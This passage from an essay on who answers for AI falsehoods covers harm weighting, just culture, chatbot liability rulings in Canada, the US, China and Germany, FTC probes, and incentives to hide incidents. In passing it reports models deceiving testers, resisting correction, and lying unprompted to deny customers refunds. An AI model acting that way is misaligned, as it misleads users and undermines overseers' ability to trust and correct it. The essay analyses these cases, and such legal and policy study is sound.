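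Shi and colleagues expect the harm from hallucination to grow in proportion to use, though a false claim may do much more harm once enough people believe it. They think harm from strategic deception could grow faster as models become more capable, and that a model resisting correction would make the harm harder to undo. These are judgements about priorities, not measurements, but a count of past harm would miss both possibilities.

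It would also leave out near misses and harm to other people. If the police had believed Claude's false murder tip, a stranger who happened to match a description could have been harmed. A model that lies to its testers may harm nobody during the test.

Weighting the separate measures by harm is more useful than replacing them with a measure of harm. Artificial Analysis does something similar in a test of legal work, where a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The graders check for hallucinations by comparing the document with the task's source material. That should catch an invented precedent, but it would miss a falsehood that someone had planted in the source material and the document repeated.

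## Who should answer for each kind of falsehood?

Weighing falsehoods by harm helps an organisation decide which ones to prevent first, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harm or be punished. Hospitals face the same problem when staff make errors. Many say they use an approach called just culture, in which managers judge people by the choices they made, whether or not a patient was hurt.

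### Console, coach or sanction

Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, explained the idea to hospital executives using four concepts: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, from an American patient safety organisation, uses the same three categories as Lorenzo and colleagues' study and gives each its own response:

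- After human error, such as programming a new infusion pump by following the directions for an old one, managers should console the person and redesign the system.
- After at-risk behaviour, such as an experienced pharmacist rushing past warnings about drug interactions, they should coach the person to see the danger and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
- After reckless behaviour, such as operating on a patient while drunk, they should consider disciplinary action.

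Someone who knowingly breaks a rule is reckless only if they also recognise the danger. ECRI criticises hospitals that punish every knowing violation, since most are workarounds for missing supplies or faulty equipment.

Managers can also ask whether someone with the same training would have done the same thing in that situation. If most colleagues would have, punishing one of them is unlikely to solve the problem. This comparison helps managers decide whether to blame an individual, but it doesn't show that a common practice is safe. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx says that doctors on ward rounds probably followed hand hygiene standards only about half the time, and that hospitals had come to accept this.

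Marx wants two equally reckless surgeons to get the same response even if only one of their patients is hurt. He holds the surgeon accountable for the choice and the organisation accountable for the harm.

### Whose choice was it?

A manager can't console a model, and disciplining one would achieve nothing. A developer can retrain it, but retraining is a redesign, whatever caused the falsehood. Just culture is useful here for examining people's choices. An investigator can ask what the developer, the deployer and the user each knew about the risk, and what a comparable company or person would have done.

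Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater has no known defects, when the shop knows that some have caught fire. If the shop had carefully tested the chatbot against its product records, the false answer is closest to human error, and the shop should repair the system. If it skipped the tests because earlier launches had gone well, that was at-risk behaviour. If staff had seen the chatbot deny the defect and launched it anyway, they were reckless. If they had instructed it to deny the defect, they were deceiving customers, which is outside these three categories.

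Just culture is a guide to how an employer should treat its staff, so it should be applied carefully when the party at fault is a company. It makes sense to console an engineer who forgot to run a test, but much less sense to console their employer, which decides how many people check the work and how much time they have. The company therefore has reason not to discipline an employee for an honest error, but the error doesn't justify refusing compensation.

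### What courts have required

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline lost even though nobody established why its chatbot was wrong. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the page it linked to, the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

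Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all four points. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know whether the chatbot had misstated the right rule or followed a wrong one.

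OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. Goldman quotes the judgment at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

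Walters lost on three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", the higher standard for public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. Third, Walters had no damages to claim.

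On negligence, Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing it would make errors. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was, which is strict liability. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described its precautions as industry-leading. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to a case in which a reader believed the claim and the plaintiff had a measurable loss and an expert of their own.

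The Hangzhou Internet Court in China considered in more detail what care a provider owes. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report that in June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about a campus. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after Liang supplied information from the university's website. It then suggested suing in the Hangzhou court, and Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

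The court held that the offer didn't bind the company, because an AI system isn't a legal person and the company had not used it to make such an offer. It also decided that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The provider had three duties:

1. It had to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits.
2. It had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong.
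3. It had to use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers.

The court found no fault because the provider had displayed warnings and used retrieval. It also found no proof of loss, and no sign that the false answer had affected Liang's application. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the court would expect more of services in areas such as healthcare and psychological counselling. Commenting on the case, law professor Cheng Xiao describes the first duty as one to achieve a result, and the accuracy duty as one to make reasonable efforts. The stricter duty depends on what the content is, whether or not anyone intended it.

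Google lost a case in Munich in May 2026 under a rule that required no fault. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the search engine's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. AI Overview then answered yes, describing the publisher as known for dubious practices and linking it to companies with which it had no connection. One of its cited sources didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained by email and then through Google's online form, but a similar answer was still appearing eight days after the first complaint.

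German courts can order anyone who causes this kind of interference with another's rights to stop, even if they were not at fault. An ordinary search engine gets more protection because it only helps users find other people's pages. The Munich court refused Google that protection because AI Overview had organised the material in its own way and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The court prohibited most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

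| Case | What the claimant had to show about the company | Did a warning or link help the company? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Lack of reasonable care | No | C$812.02 |
| Walters | Negligence, or actual malice for a public figure | Yes | Claim failed |
| Liang | Fault | Yes | Claim failed |
| Munich publisher | No fault needed | No | Order to stop |

Cai concludes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States are increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. The results are more mixed than that suggests, but differences between the cases make them less contradictory than they look. Moffatt lost money because of a careless statement and got most of it back. Walters and Liang proved neither carelessness nor loss. The Munich publisher wanted the claims to stop, and a court can reasonably order that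 without deciding whether anyone was to blame. The cases come from four legal systems, though, so they don't establish a common rule.

The main disagreement is about warnings. An article from the think tank AEI argues that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' problems, since disclosure helped OpenAI win. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little left to litigate. A warning is a better defence against a user who ignored it than against the person the falsehood is about. The Munich publisher, for example, couldn't make other people check the links. The Munich court also observed that AI Overview would be much less useful if users had to check every answer.

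### A planted claim under the German ruling

The Munich court based its ruling mainly on claims that appeared in AI Overview but not in its sources. A planted falsehood is already in the source, so this reasoning would apply less clearly to a chatbot that repeated a seller's claim about the Apollo 9 wristband. But some of the claims about the publisher may have come from anonymous customer reviews. The court still held Google responsible for those, because AI Overview had reworded them and Google had not shown them to be true.

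Four days later, another German court treated AI summaries differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court found that the search company neither controlled the content of the summaries nor presented it as its own commercial communication, and had only created the technical conditions for displaying other people's content. This was a trademark case, so the court didn't have to decide who answers for a false statement. But the ruling shows that judges can disagree about whose words a summary contains, which would matter in a case about a planted falsehood.

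### Claims and investigations without a ruling

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025. It alleged that AI Overview had falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. If Wolf River proves those losses, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). In October the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi,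 2026). The agency also planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in the same report.

That investigation is about safety incidents in general, but an earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, under way since 2023, concerned falsehoods more directly. FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* reports that the agency demanded OpenAI's advertising about accuracy, its statements about the product's limits, and its research into what consumers understood. In a deception case, the FTC must show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers, but it doesn't have to prove intent. The agency could therefore act against a company that oversold its chatbot's accuracy even if every false answer was an accident.

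### People who deceive on purpose

Someone who uses AI to lie is liable for the lie much as if they had written it themselves. Fraud law also helps with the supplement sellers who were hard to classify by intention. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that fraud covers false statements by someone who knows they are false, does not believe them, or recklessly does not care whether they are true. A seller who never bothered to check could therefore be committing fraud. A seller who sincerely believed in the pills would not be, however foolish the belief, but might still have broken consumer protection law.

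Finding the deceiver is often harder than proving the deception. A court in London or Washington has little power over whoever runs the Pravda network from Crimea. Search engines and chatbot companies can act without a court by removing sites from their indexes, closing accounts or refusing advertising. They can also act on weaker evidence, such as hundreds of near-identical pages appearing on the same day. But they risk punishing the wrong person. The writer of the April Fool's story about bees deserved, at most, a label marking it as a joke. It would be sensible to exclude or label any misleading page, whatever the reason for it, but to ban only people who planted one on purpose and have had a chance to reply.

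A provider may also have to answer for its users' deception. In May 2026, Jiang reported in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that a Hangzhou court had ordered two AI companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. According to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), the court also ordered the companies to stop the service, which wrote the posts from users' input. The users' part in the deception didn't excuse the companies, but this was probably an easier case than one about a general-purpose chatbot, because fake endorsements seem to have been a large part of the service's purpose.

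For a general-purpose chatbot, a court could ask whether the company should have foreseen the misuse and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. American judges sometimes treat leaving out a precaution as negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose planted claims cost a chatbot's users $2 million a year. A source filter that prevented 30% of that harm would save them $600,000, so a company that refused to spend $200,000 on it would be negligent. If the filter prevented only 5%, it would save $100,000, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Whether the company is negligent depends on estimates that the two sides would dispute, but not on anyone's intentions. The answer also changes as companies learn more. Reporters have shown how easily one web page can mislead a chatbot, so a search company can't easily claim that it couldn't have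 foreseen planted claims.

### Should accountability follow intent?

There are good reasons to treat deceivers more harshly than people who make honest errors. Deceivers can usually choose to stop, so the threat of punishment may change what they do. Punishing honest errors as severely could discourage useful products and lead staff to hide problems. Most people also think lying is worse than being wrong.

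Accountability cannot simply follow intent when a model lies without instructions, as some did to deny customers refunds in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the model would be the only party to hold responsible, and it has no money and no legal personality. A customer it lied to would be worse off than one who heard the same statement from a careless employee.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that liability rules based on a speaker's state of mind could protect AI companies merely because their systems don't have intentions as people do. They want courts to hold the people who design, deploy and use these systems to objective standards instead, such as reasonable care, strict liability or a presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. In defamation law, the actual malice rule protects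 people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program can't be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin would treat a chatbot that defames people more like a defective product than a careless journalist.

The Munich court reasoned similarly about opinions. It gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression because an algorithm had generated the opinion, and no person had arrived at it as a conviction.

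In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) want defamation law to leave more "breathing space" for hallucinations, which they consider inevitable and sometimes desirable. They would require developers to warn users and to keep search records for a limited time. The law would treat a developer that did both as a distributor of information, and would treat users who carelessly spread a defamatory hallucination like journalists who relied on a bad source.

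The best reply to Ayres and Balkin is that fear of liability can influence a company even if its program can't feel fear. A developer facing large claims might make its chatbot refuse all questions about living people, including politicians. The Georgia court worried that Walters's argument would make it impossible to run a language model without liability for its errors. But when Google argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible, the court found that Google had offered no evidence. Companies are in the best position to document how much liability would restrict their products.

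Objective standards also need someone to set them. Goldman warns that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard. As with hand hygiene, if every developer releases models that guess, comparing one developer with the others will make guessing look reasonable. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents is a better test, because a whole industry can fail it.

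Much of the disagreement goes away if correction, compensation and punishment have different conditions. A company can correct a false claim whoever caused it. A victim can get compensation from a company that failed to take reasonable care, or from insurance funded by everyone who uses the service. Punishment can depend on intent or recklessness. New Zealand's health system works roughly like this, according to Marx. Patients hurt by a medical error go to a public compensation scheme instead of suing the doctor, but they can report the doctor to the regulator if they think the doctor was reckless.

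### "It was a hallucination"

If deliberate falsehoods carry heavier penalties, deceivers have a reason to present them as accidents. A shop that told its chatbot to deny a defect could claim the model made the answer up, and a seller could claim the same about a fake trial in an advertisement. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, since models do make such things up and the company usually holds the logs.

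The excuse that an AI hallucinated doesn't help where the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. It would not have helped Air Canada to show that its chatbot had hallucinated, because the airline still had to take reasonable care that the answer was right. Lawyers who have filed cases invented by ChatGPT were also still responsible for checking them. The excuse works best where liability depends on what somebody knew, as in cases of fraud or actual malice.

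In those cases, a duty to keep records would help, and courts could draw conclusions from missing ones. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could reason similarly about a shop that couldn't produce its chatbot's instructions. It should be more careful if the shop is small and its supplier never gave it access to the logs, or if the records were deleted to protect customers' privacy.

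### Would strict liability discourage reports?

A judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court argued in Song and Wu's report that strict liability at this stage could discourage innovation. It might also make companies less willing to report incidents, because a company that has to pay for every false answer that causes harm may prefer not to disclose the ones it finds.

A simple calculation shows when concealment pays. Suppose reporting an incident leads to a liability of L. If the company conceals it, there is a chance q that someone finds out anyway, and the company then pays L plus a penalty P for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when:

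L < q(L + P), which means P > L(1 − q)/q

The penalty has to be larger than the liability if half of concealed incidents come to light, and more than nine times the liability if only one in ten does. Most false answers occur in private conversations, so the chance of discovery is probably low. Even when nobody is trying to avoid liability, news of an error can spread slowly, as it did with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

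A fault-based rule leaves this problem in place and in one respect makes it worse. Under strict liability, the company owes the same amount whatever cause it reports. When liability depends on fault, an honest account of what staff knew could lose the company the case, so it might avoid investigating at all. Just culture has a similar weakness if managers use reports to look for reckless staff.

Aviation dealt with this by creating what Marx calls a safe haven for people who report. An AI regulator could do the same by accepting confidential reports and barring claimants from using them as evidence. Claimants could still rely on their own screenshots, as Moffatt did. The regulator could also reduce the penalties for companies that report promptly. If reporting halved the liability in the calculation above, the concealment penalty needed at a one-in-ten chance of discovery would fall from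 nine times the full liability to four times. But reducing compensation would leave victims with less money unless a fund or an insurer made up the difference, so it would be fairer to reduce fines instead.
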